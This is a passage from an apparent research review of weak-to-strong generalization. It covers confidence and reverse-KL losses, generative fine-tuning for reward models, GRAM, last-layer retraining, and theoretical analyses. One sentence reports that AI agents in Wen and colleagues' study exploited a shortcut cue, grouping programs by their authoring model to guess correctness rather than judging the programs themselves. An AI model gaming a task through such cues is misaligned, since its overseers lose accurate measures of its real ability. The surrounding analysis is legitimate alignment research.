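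A third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student ignored the random errors but learned the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

The same dependence appeared on the language benchmarks, in a test using several sets of labels with the same error rate as the weak model but with mistakes on different questions. Students learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than a real weak model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

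Treating a weak model's errors as random does not work well. Burns and colleagues tried a loss function designed for noisy labels and tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The added noise made students copy the supervisor less, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout did not help significantly either.

### Losses that let the student disagree

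What did help on the language benchmarks was a loss that rewards the student for trusting itself. Burns and colleagues call it the auxiliary confidence loss:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ is $f(x)$ rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping at the best point added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 before.

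The order of learning likely explains this. By the time $\alpha$ is large, the student has fitted the directions with the most variance, and the second term keeps it to those predictions when the supervisor disagrees. If those directions contained the supervisor's mistakes, the loss would strengthen the mistakes instead. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with naive fine-tuning.

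In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the change is to the way the loss compares the two models' predictions. Standard training on weak labels minimizes, up to a constant, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the supervisor's probabilities $q$ to the student's probabilities $p$. The paper minimizes the reverse divergence instead:

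$$\text{forward: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.99. The forward loss is 2.09 nats and the reverse loss is 0.86, so the reverse loss penalizes a confident student less for contradicting an unsure supervisor. If the supervisor gives a correct answer only 0.05 and the student gives it 0.95, both losses are 2.65 nats. Reversing the divergence should therefore help more with mistakes the supervisor is unsure about than with confident ones.

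Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $F^*$ be the correct label probabilities, $F_w$ the supervisor's predictions and $F_{sw}$ the student's. If training on the reverse loss changes only the student's last layer, and if some setting of that layer would give the correct probabilities exactly, then

$$\text{KL}(F^*, F_{sw}) \leq \text{KL}(F^*, F_w) - \text{KL}(F_{sw}, F_w)$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree, even without early stopping. The student improves on the supervisor because its last layer can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. If it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, the disagreement would be zero and the theorem would guarantee no improvement, as with the SciQ probes.

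The assumption that the student's features can produce the correct answer is close to the linear interpretation of salience. Real models satisfy this assumption only partly. A second theorem relaxes it but adds error terms, which shrink as the number of weak labels grows and as the student's best achievable error falls. In the paper's experiments, reverse losses performed better than the standard ones in most settings and were more robust to noisy labels.

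### Where the two explanations agree and differ

If "salient" means standing out against other concepts, the two explanations are largely the same. Training fits concepts early if they account for much of the variation in the student's activations, and early stopping or a confidence loss can then keep them. Few-label separability with an L2 penalty similarly favors high-variance concepts. Correctness would score high in the first version of the invented example and low in the swapped version.

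The linear reading doesn't distinguish the two versions of the example, because a probe trained on enough correct labels would predict correctness perfectly in both. Yet the student's best PGR is 1 in one version and 0 in the other, so high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee any weak-to-strong gain.

The explanations also differ on whether the student needs to have learned anything in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev et al., 2025) studies networks whose lower layer is random and fixed, so that only the top layer learns. A student with many random features, trained only on the labels of a teacher with few, could outperform the teacher if training stopped early. That student had not learned the concept before it saw the labels, so a gain can't require salience in the sense of stored knowledge, although the largest directions in the student's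 features still have to suit the task.

For language models, pretraining seems necessary in practice. BERT lost its resistance to random label errors when it started from random weights, and students from early snapshots of Pythia and OLMo failed to beat their supervisors. Both explanations predict this, because pretraining could create the concept and also make it account for most of the variance.

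In experiments that held the supervisor's error rate fixed but changed which examples it mislabeled, the students' results varied widely. The student and the target concept stayed the same, so any salience score computed from the student's activations and the correct labels would have stayed the same too. A measure of the target concept alone can't predict this variation, and a useful one would also have to account for how easily the student learns the supervisor's errors.

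Resisting a supervisor's errors does not guarantee good generalization either. On chess puzzles, as on the language benchmarks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but on chess they recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. Some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than the same models did without fine-tuning.

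## Generative fine-tuning before weak supervision in reward modeling, 2023

In the 2023 study, Burns and colleagues improved their poor reward-modeling result by continuing the student's language-model training on text from the task before giving it any weak labels. They aimed to make the task more salient to the student, as product reviews had made sentiment salient to the 2017 model. This helped more than stopping training before the student overfit, which would have fixed only a small part of the problem.

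Burns and colleagues called this step generative fine-tuning. It is a form of task-adaptive pretraining, but they followed it with training on weak labels instead of the correct labels Gururangan and colleagues had used.

### The experiment step by step

The data were comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each record has a conversation ending with a user's message, two or more candidate replies, and a labeler's choices between pairs of replies. The procedure was as follows:

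1. Drop the labelers' choices and join each reply to its conversation. A conversation with four replies becomes four texts.
2. Train the pretrained student to predict the next token in these texts.
3. Replace the student's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a linear layer that outputs a single number, the reward.
4. Produce weak labels with a small reward model. Each label is its estimate of the probability that the second reply is better.
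5. Train the student on the weak labels for one epoch.
6. For the strong ceiling, put another copy of the student through steps 2 and 3 and train it on correct choices.

The loss in step 2 treats both replies in a comparison alike, so it would be the same if the labeler had chosen the other reply. In principle, the student learns nothing about the labelers' preferences at this stage.

Even then, reward models did not usually start from a raw pretrained model. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) started theirs from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. Burns and colleagues reused the comparison data to avoid adding a new source of supervision, so their texts included the replies that labelers had ranked last. Including those replies may even help, because a reward model has to recognize bad replies as well as good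 ones.

### Results

PGR was about 10% without generative fine-tuning, which raised it by "approximately 10-20%". Burns and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points, but a relative increase of 20% would have taken PGR to only 12%, which doesn't fit their other figures. When they also stopped training at the point where the model did best on correct test labels, PGR reached roughly 30 to 40%.

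The 30 to 40% figure relies on correct labels to choose the stopping point, so it indicates what better stopping rules might achieve rather than what a developer with only weak labels could get. Burns and colleagues call it competitive with their results on language benchmarks and chess, but the main results on those tasks did not use correct labels in this way.

Generative fine-tuning was still the best method they found for reward modeling. They had also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. Bootstrapping improved the chess results but not the reward modeling results. They suggested applying generative fine-tuning to the other tasks in future work.

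### Adjusting the ceiling

Generative fine-tuning also improved reward models trained on correct labels. With the old ceiling, PGR would have included some of this general improvement as if it came from weak supervision, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra step. The invented accuracies below illustrate this and some other cases.

| Case | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
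|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 60% | 62% | 80% | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Extra step, old ceiling | 60% | 66% | 80% | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Extra step, adjusted ceiling | 60% | 66% | 82% | 6/22 = 0.27 |
| Step adds 2 points to student and ceiling | 60% | 64% | 82% | 4/22 = 0.18 |
| Step adds 2 points to all three models | 62% | 64% | 82% | 2/20 = 0.10 |

The adjustment lowers PGR from 0.30 to 0.27 in this example. It would matter more if the student were already close to the ceiling.

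The fourth row shows a problem that the adjustment doesn't fix. The step helps the student and the ceiling equally, so it does nothing special for weak supervision, yet PGR still rises from 0.10 to 0.18. In general, if the supervisor stays the same, PGR rises whenever

$$\text{student's gain} > \text{old PGR} \times \text{ceiling's gain}$$

With an old PGR of 0.10, the student has to gain only a tenth as much as the ceiling to keep PGR from falling. In the invented example, adding 4.7 points to both models would raise PGR to 0.27, the same rise as in the third row.

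In another version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisors generative fine-tuning as well, and PGR still rose. Equal accuracy gains for all three models would have left PGR unchanged, as in the last row, so this result rules that out. Generative fine-tuning may still help large models more than small ones, whatever labels they train on afterwards.

A developer may care less about these distinctions. In the invented example, the student's accuracy rises from 62% to 66% without any new labels, which is useful whether or not the ceiling changes. The distinctions matter if we want to know whether salience caused the rise.

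### What else could explain the gain

Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy in this experiment, so they did not show that preferences became more salient to the student. At least two other explanations for the result are possible.

One possible explanation for the gain is that the student became familiar with the text, which may also explain the gains from task-adaptive pretraining. The students were base models, which had only been through pretraining, and much pretraining text looks nothing like a conversation with an assistant. If familiarity explains the gain, unrelated properties of a reply should also have become easier to read from the student.

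The other possible explanation is that information leaked through the replies, a problem Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Some replies may have come from people or from models stronger than the student, in which case generative fine-tuning would show the student better answers than it could write itself. This would not happen when people supervise a model more capable than any available writer.

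Replies from several writers could also leak information in a less obvious way. Suppose half the replies come from a strong model and half from a weak one. Identifying which model is writing helps the student predict the rest of the reply, just as tracking sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. If labelers usually prefer the strong model's replies, a feature that identifies the writer also predicts the labelers' choices. Weak labels could then train the student to use this feature, which would raise its accuracy even if it were no better at judging what makes a reply good.

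Wen and colleagues saw AI agents exploit this kind of cue. In one of their datasets, the task was to say which computer programs, written by several language models, were correct. The agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs.

Burns and colleagues suggested collecting replies only from weaker models. This would remove the examples of superior answers, although the replies would also have to come from a single model to remove the cue about the writer. Another control is to train the student only on the users' messages, without the replies. A third is to compare probes before and after generative fine-tuning. The final layer of a reward model computes the reward as $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}(x, y)$, so its preference between two replies is

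$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top [\mathbf{h}(x, y_2) - \mathbf{h}(x, y_1)]\big)$$

A linear probe on the difference between the two activation vectors is therefore a reward model with every layer frozen except the last. We could plot its few-label curve for correct preference labels and for an unrelated property, such as which reply contains more numerals. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

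| Explanation | Replies from one weaker model only | Users' messages only | Few-label curve for preferences | Few-label curve for an unrelated property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences become more salient | gain remains | gain mostly disappears | rises | little change |
| Text becomes familiar | gain remains | part of the gain remains | rises | rises |
| Replies leak information | gain disappears | gain disappears | rises | little change |

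The few-label curve for preferences rises in every row, so a rise alone would not confirm the salience explanation. There would also have to be a gain from the weaker model's replies and little change in the unrelated property. More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case the results would fall between the rows.

### Reward models that start from chat models

Many later reward models start from models already trained to follow instructions in conversations, which have seen a great deal of text like the texts in step 2. Human preferences are still not easy to elicit from these models. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two of them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. When asked to read both replies and name the better one, Gemma-2B-it scored 48.3% and Llama3-8B-it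 52.0%, while guessing would give 50%.

The models may still have represented reply quality despite these scores, since a probe might have found a representation that the prompt did not elicit. Llama3-8B-it reached 68.8% after training on 43,750 correct preference labels, while Gemma-2B-it reached only 52.4% after training on four times as many. If salience is measured by how few labels a model needs to learn a concept, preferences were much more salient to the larger model.

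He and colleagues then used unlabeled replies without training the models to generate them. They had the reward model label the remaining comparisons, kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 0.8, and trained it on these together with the original correct labels. After three rounds, the Llama model scored 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a copy trained on correct labels for the whole dataset of about 700,000 comparisons. The Gemma model scored 62.5%, compared with 65.8% for its fully labeled copy. This closed 88% of the Llama model's gap and 76% of the Gemma model's gap without further correct labels. Some of the gain may come from repeated training on the original labels, which were included in every round.

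The procedure did not repair a bias that the Gemma model had picked up from its labels. One part of RewardBench tends to favor long replies and another tends to favor simple ones. The first round of training on correct labels lowered the model's score on the "simple" part from 50.0% to 36.0%, and after three rounds of self-labeling it was 35.7%. Unlabeled replies can evidently strengthen whatever concept the model has already learned, right or wrong.

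### Preference-model pretraining and GRAM

Another approach is to add a training stage that resembles the final task more closely than next-token prediction does. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference model pretraining. Before fine-tuning on human preferences, the models were trained on large public collections of comparisons, such as Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of votes. This was meant to reduce the number of human labels needed afterwards. Votes are a kind of preference label, so this stage teaches a model about preferences directly, while generative fine-tuning is supposed to make them salient without labels.

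Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, came closer to the 2023 experiment. Their reward model reads a prompt and two replies, then outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. They trained it in two stages:

1. Given only the prompt $x$, generate both replies, one after the other. The loss is $-\log p([y_a, y_b] \mid x)$ and needs no preference labels.
2. Given the prompt and both replies, predict which one people preferred.

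In Burns and colleagues' version, the student sees one reply at a time. In GRAM's first stage, the model sees the first reply while predicting the second, which Wang and colleagues argue gives it some general knowledge of how replies compare. They used the same 400,000 comparisons in both stages but ignored the preferences in the first stage.

The second stage also uses label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with $1 - \epsilon$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the preferred and the rejected reply, the loss becomes

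$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta$$

The first term is the usual reward-modeling loss, and the second penalizes overconfidence. Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$, and training does not push the model's confidence in any label above 90%.

To see how much the first stage contributed, we have to separate its effect from those of the other changes. The table gives accuracy on test comparisons from the same source as the training data and on RewardBench, which comes from other sources.

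| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B, same source | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | Llama 3.2 3B, same source | Llama 3.2 3B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a score for one reply | 69.3% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Outputs "A" or "B" | 66.8% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Outputs "A" or "B", label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| GRAM, which adds the first stage | 70.4% | 85.1% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

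The first stage added 4.4 points on RewardBench with the 8B model and 4.6 with the 3B model. Label smoothing alone added less than a point, but Wang and colleagues call it critical to GRAM, so the first stage and label smoothing may work better together than separately. Both Llama models were instruction-tuned and had already seen many conversations, so familiarity with chat text is unlikely to explain the whole gain, unless the models benefited from getting used to seeing two replies in a row.

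Wang and colleagues also tested whether the unlabeled text has to match the task. They ran the first stage on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of replies, then trained on 5,000 preference labels for summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the unlabeled pairs included nothing related to summarization, 71.6% with a general mix that included some summaries, and 74.7% when all the pairs were summaries. Replies about other tasks therefore accounted for 10.9 of the 18.2 points gained. If the first stage worked only by making one particular concept salient, we would expect those replies to help much less, but preferences may have a lot in common across tasks.

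GRAM can also adapt to a new task with few labels. After both stages of training, the researchers fine-tuned it on 3,000 preference labels for summaries. It reached 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on 92,000 such labels. But GRAM had already learned from 400,000 general preference labels, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the unlabeled stage.

These experiments show that fine-tuning a model to generate replies first gives a better reward model, but they did not test weak supervision, because the second-stage labels did not come from a weaker model. Testing whether the first stage also helps a student disagree with a weak supervisor's mistakes would require replacing the second-stage labels with a small model's predictions and comparing the student with a ceiling that had also been through the first stage.

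### Whether AI agents tried this step

The 2026 project in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods would have been well suited to such a test. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, which was a base model, as in the 2023 experiment. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The training data for the chat task contained pairs of replies, so the agents had all the text they needed for generative fine-tuning.

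Wen and colleagues do not list generative fine-tuning among their methods. They tuned four baselines by hand: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. They also tested a prompt without training. They sorted the agents' ideas into ten named families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function, and an eleventh called "other". None of the named families is further language-model training, but "other" may include it.

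In the more successful version of the project, people gave each agent a short, vague starting point. One of these, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Such starting points favor methods that make better use of what the student already represents, and three of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail work this way. One of them, which they call Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75 on the chat data. It gives high scores to training examples whose weak label a probe can predict from the frozen student's activations and whose neighbors in activation space have the same label. The student then trains only on the higher-scoring half.

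Generative fine-tuning would instead change those activations before any method used them, which might help where the project failed, on Anthropic's production data. The method the team tried there got its initial guess at the correct labels by asking the base model which of two replies was better and comparing the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". These probabilities were too close together to correct many of the weak labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the model's knowledge badly, and suggest letting the model reason before it answers or scoring the text of each reply. Another possibility is to continue the model's language-model training on the production conversations. A larger gap between the two probabilities would then be a direct sign that preferences had become easier to elicit.

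## Training on weak labels makes the true concept easier to read

Generative fine-tuning changes a student's activations before the student has seen any labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels changes them too, because it updates every layer. Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, though we might expect the supervisor's mistakes to make it harder.

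### Five ways to use the labels

They compared five ways of training the student on a subset of their language benchmarks. All the probes were linear and took the activations just before the output layer as input.

| Training | Labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained student | weak | below 72% |
| Probe on the pretrained student | correct | 72% |
| Fine-tuning | weak | noticeably below 78% |
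| Fine-tuning, then a probe | weak, then correct | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | correct | 82% |

With correct labels, fine-tuning beat probing by 10 points. Fine-tuning on weak labels and then probing with correct ones closed 6 points of that gap.

The probes that scored 72% and 78% were the same kind of classifier, and both learned from correct labels. The first used the student's activations from before it trained only on its supervisor's predictions, and the second used its activations from after. Some of those predictions were wrong, but the student's activations still came to separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

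The student's output layer is also a linear function of these activations, but it was fitted to the weak labels and scored noticeably below 78%. Some of the student's mistakes therefore came from how its last layer weighted the activations, not from what the activations contained. In that sense, the weak labels improved the representation more than the output. A developer with only weak labels can't get the extra accuracy, because the final probe has to be trained on correct labels.

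Burns and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then eliciting it with probe-based methods, which take little compute. They had found probes useful for trying out ideas. When they froze both models and trained only probes, the weak-to-strong results followed the same trends as with fine-tuning. They also trained a probe on the frozen student before fine-tuning all the layers, but this did no better than naive fine-tuning.

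The 6-point gain has other possible explanations. The pretrained student may already have represented the concept well in its middle layers, and fine-tuning may only have made it readable from the last layer, where the probe was applied. In Odonnat and colleagues' sweep of other models, probing a better location gained 2 to 3.5 points without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on any labels might also adapt the last layer to classification. Fine-tuning the student on random labels before fitting the same probe would test this, but none of the five conditions did so.

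### Refitting only the last layer

Burns and colleagues related their result to a finding about shortcuts, which are irrelevant features that usually agree with the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on data containing such features. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Networks are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate.

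A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognize the birds but also relied on the background. Even a network trained only on images whose background matched the bird scored 94% on grey backgrounds, against 38.4% on the original ones.

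They then replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted to the frozen features on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The table includes three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair color and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of groups such as religions.

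| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The refit takes few correct labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the balanced set as small relative to the number of features (2,048 for their image network), which implies hundreds of labels rather than thousands. They therefore used an L1 penalty, and they averaged ten classifiers fitted to different balanced subsets. However, someone has to know which examples break the shortcut to balance the set. They kept every example from the smallest group and cut the other groups to the same size, so the size of the smallest group limits how much data is available.

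In weak supervision, the most useful labels would be correct labels on examples the supervisor gets wrong. A developer doesn't know in advance which examples those are, but if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, correct labels for 200 random examples will include about 40 of them.

Weak supervision is also harder than Waterbirds because the shortcut, copying the supervisor, agrees with every training label. In Waterbirds the labels are correct, so the bird agrees with all of them and the background with only 95%. A better comparison is an experiment in which Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one, and both halves agreed with every training label. The networks, which started from random weights, got 0% accuracy on images whose halves disagreed. A probe could still recover the harder half when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but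 not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. An easy enough rule may therefore keep a network from learning a difficult concept at all, in which case refitting the last layer can't help.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

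### Follow-ups on language models

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, report that probe accuracy rose after weak-to-strong training for every concept they tested, and rose more for sentiment than for intent. I would give this apparent replication almost no weight. Several of their headline figures are the same as those of Burns and colleagues, including a rise in PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence loss. They say they used GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's API and replaced the output layers, which the API doesn't let customers do. They also give results for reward modeling, although their setup describes only language benchmarks and chess, and none of their 22 listed tasks is about intent.

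EleutherAI's experiments are more informative, though they tested a different use of probes. The team fitted probes to the activations of the pretrained Llama 3 8B at layer 16 of 32, using the weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other gave each example the majority label of its 50 nearest neighbors. The team hoped that strong regularization would bias the probes toward whatever was salient in the activations, and tried three ways of using them:

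- They used the probe's predictions directly, with no fine-tuning.
- They dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then fine-tuned the student on the rest.
- They replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions and fine-tuned the student on those.

All three did poorly compared with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though they occasionally did better on individual datasets. Changing the layer, penalty or number of neighbors did not clearly improve the results.

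EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training set after learning from the weak labels. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, and EleutherAI concluded that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

That conclusion is plausible for models of this size, but the experiments don't test the two-stage method that Burns and colleagues suggested. EleutherAI's probes read the student before weak training, when the concept should be less linear. The retraining experiment restarted from the pretrained model each time, so only the labels carried over between rounds, and any improvement in the activations was lost. A direct test would fit probes to the student after weak training, once with weak labels and once with a few correct ones.

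### How flawed labels can move features in the right direction

Most theories of weak-to-strong generalization keep the student's features fixed and train only a linear layer on top, so they can't describe a change from 72% to 78%. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) still uses this setup. Its student stops training early, when it has imitated the simpler components of its supervisor's predictions but the remaining components have barely moved from zero.

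Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study both fixed and changing features. In one of their fixed-feature models, pretraining has amplified one direction in the student's features, and $\zeta$ is the correlation between that direction and the target. As the dimension and the datasets grow, the student's error minus the supervisor's error approaches

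$$\Delta - \zeta^2 \Delta_\Gamma$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference without pretraining and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. The benefit of pretraining therefore grows with the square of the alignment, and at $\zeta = 0.5$ it is a quarter of its maximum. In simulations with an optimally regularized supervisor, the student never won when $\zeta$ was small, but could win when it was larger. Here $\zeta$ is a kind of salience, and training on weak labels can't change it.

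In their other model, the features can change. The correct output is the sum of an easy component and a hard one, which depend on different directions of the input, $\boldsymbol{\beta}_e$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_h$. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the easy component is vocabulary and grammar, which are specific to the language, and the hard component is logical reasoning, which is useful everywhere. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining, and the supervisor starts from random weights.

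Each model takes one gradient step on its first layer. To a first approximation, this step moves every neuron's weights along the same vector, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels:

$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \mathbf{x}_i$$

Suppose the easy component is $\mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol{\beta}_e$ and the hard one is $(\mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol{\beta}_h)^2 - 1$. Inputs with a large positive value along $\boldsymbol{\beta}_e$ get high labels and those with a large negative value get low ones, so the label-weighted average of the inputs points along $\boldsymbol{\beta}_e$. Inputs with positive and negative values along $\boldsymbol{\beta}_h$ get the same labels and cancel out. The supervisor therefore learns the easy direction and misses the hard one. When the student takes a step on the supervisor's labels, it learns the easy direction and keeps the hard one.

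The same average shows why label errors do limited damage to features. If a feature is 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and the labels are also 1 and −1, the average product of feature and label is 1 with perfect labels and 0.6 with labels that are right 80% of the time. The weak labels therefore move the weights 60% as far in the right direction. They also move the weights toward anything that correlates with the supervisor's errors, which is one way a model can end up with a better representation but a biased output.

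Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's weights align with both the easy and the hard direction, but they don't bound its test error. They note that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. Their theoretical model also gives the student the hard direction from the start, so the weak labels add an easy concept the student lacked rather than elicit a hidden one.

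*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes many steps of gradient descent on a two-layer nonlinear convolutional network supervised by a linear one. When data is scarce relative to the noise, the student fits its training set closely, and whether it generalizes depends on how much data it has. With plenty of data, the student corrects the supervisor's label errors early in training, but further training can make it worse. Like the students in the random-feature networks, this student is not pretrained.

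### Finding a direction inside a known subspace

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Awano and Suzuki, gives the theory closest to the idea that labels only point to a concept. Inputs are random vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the correct reward is a sum of components, one per task, each depending on a single direction. In pretraining, the student has learned a subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains the target direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, but not $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ itself. For a reward model, this might mean that the student has a few hundred features related to answer quality but hasn't learned which combination matters.

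The student, a two-layer network, then learns from the supervisor as follows:

1. Draw an input from the student's own distribution, which lies almost entirely within the subspace.
2. Get the supervisor's reward $z$ for it, limit $z$ to a small range, and replace it with $z e^z$.
3. Take one gradient step on the student's first layer, rescale each neuron's weights to length 1, and repeat with a new input.

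The replacement in step 2 makes $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ easier to find. The target component is uncorrelated with any linear or quadratic function of the input, so the supervisor's raw rewards give only a weak signal about $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. The series for $z e^z$ is $z + z^2 + z^3/2 + \cdots$, and the higher powers of $z$ introduce a correlation with a quadratic function of the input, which gives a much stronger signal.

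Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the student's neurons for the task align with $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ after about $s^{3/2}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of $d$. The table compares this with the number of samples needed to train the supervisor on correct labels, where $p$ measures how hard the component is to detect. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the sample counts compare.

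| Model | Samples needed | $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$, $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that doesn't know the subspace | $d^{\,p-1}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Supervisor that knows the subspace | $d^{\,p/2} s^{(p-2)/2}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Student that knows the subspace, trained on weak labels | $s^{3/2}$ | $10^{3}$ |

The subspace helps partly because the student starts closer to the target. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the target, compared with 0.1 for a random direction in the right 100 dimensions. The gradient signal is very weak at low correlations, so starting at a higher correlation saves many steps. Inputs that vary only within the subspace also add less noise.

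The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the supervisor's neurons are already nearly aligned with $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, with an error of at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$. It also doesn't guarantee that the student's alignment error falls below the supervisor's. The theorem therefore explains how a student can locate a concept efficiently, but not how it corrects its supervisor's mistakes about that concept.

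Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its features for other tasks if those tasks have more neurons than the target task. Standard fine-tuning on the task's true reward makes the student forget features whose directions are similar to $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. But their standard fine-tuning also uses inputs from all $d$ dimensions and doesn't transform the labels, so the advantage doesn't come from the labels being weak. Their experiments on synthetic data agree with the theorems. Nobody has checked whether a real language model's knowledge of a task has this form, with a known subspace and an unknown direction inside it.

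### Salience before and after training

Salience therefore has to be measured at a stated point in training. Before training on weak labels, a score such as few-label separability depends on the student, the concept and the text. Afterwards, it also depends on the supervisor, the number of weak labels and when training stopped, so the 72% and 78% probe accuracies measure different quantities.

Only a salience score measured before weak training can forecast the gain from that training. Yao and colleagues measured salience at this stage, fitting a probe to every layer of every pretraining snapshot. A score measured afterwards is partly a result of the gain it is meant to predict. The student's output layer and the probe use the same activations, so both tend to do well when weak training has gone well.

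The later score is more useful for finding where a student falls short. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, the 4 points between the probe's 78% and the 82% ceiling are roughly the loss due to the activations, and the difference between the student's own score and 78% is the loss due to its last layer. A few hundred correct labels might fix the last layer but would improve the activations much less. The split is approximate because a probe trained on more correct labels might have scored above 78%.

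A low score before training also doesn't rule out a gain. If the student's representations narrow the concept down only to a subspace, a probe trained on ten correct labels would probably do badly, because many directions in the subspace would fit those labels equally well. Thousands of labels from a supervisor could still lead the student to the right direction.

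## Testing whether measured salience predicts weak-to-strong gains

A salience score taken before weak training is useful only if it predicts the gains from that training. Two groups have tested such predictions on real language models. One varied the supervisor while keeping the student fixed, and the other varied the student while keeping the supervisor fixed. The salience hypothesis also predicts that the same student will gain more on some concepts than on others, but neither group designed its study to test this.

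### Which of the supervisor's errors reach the student

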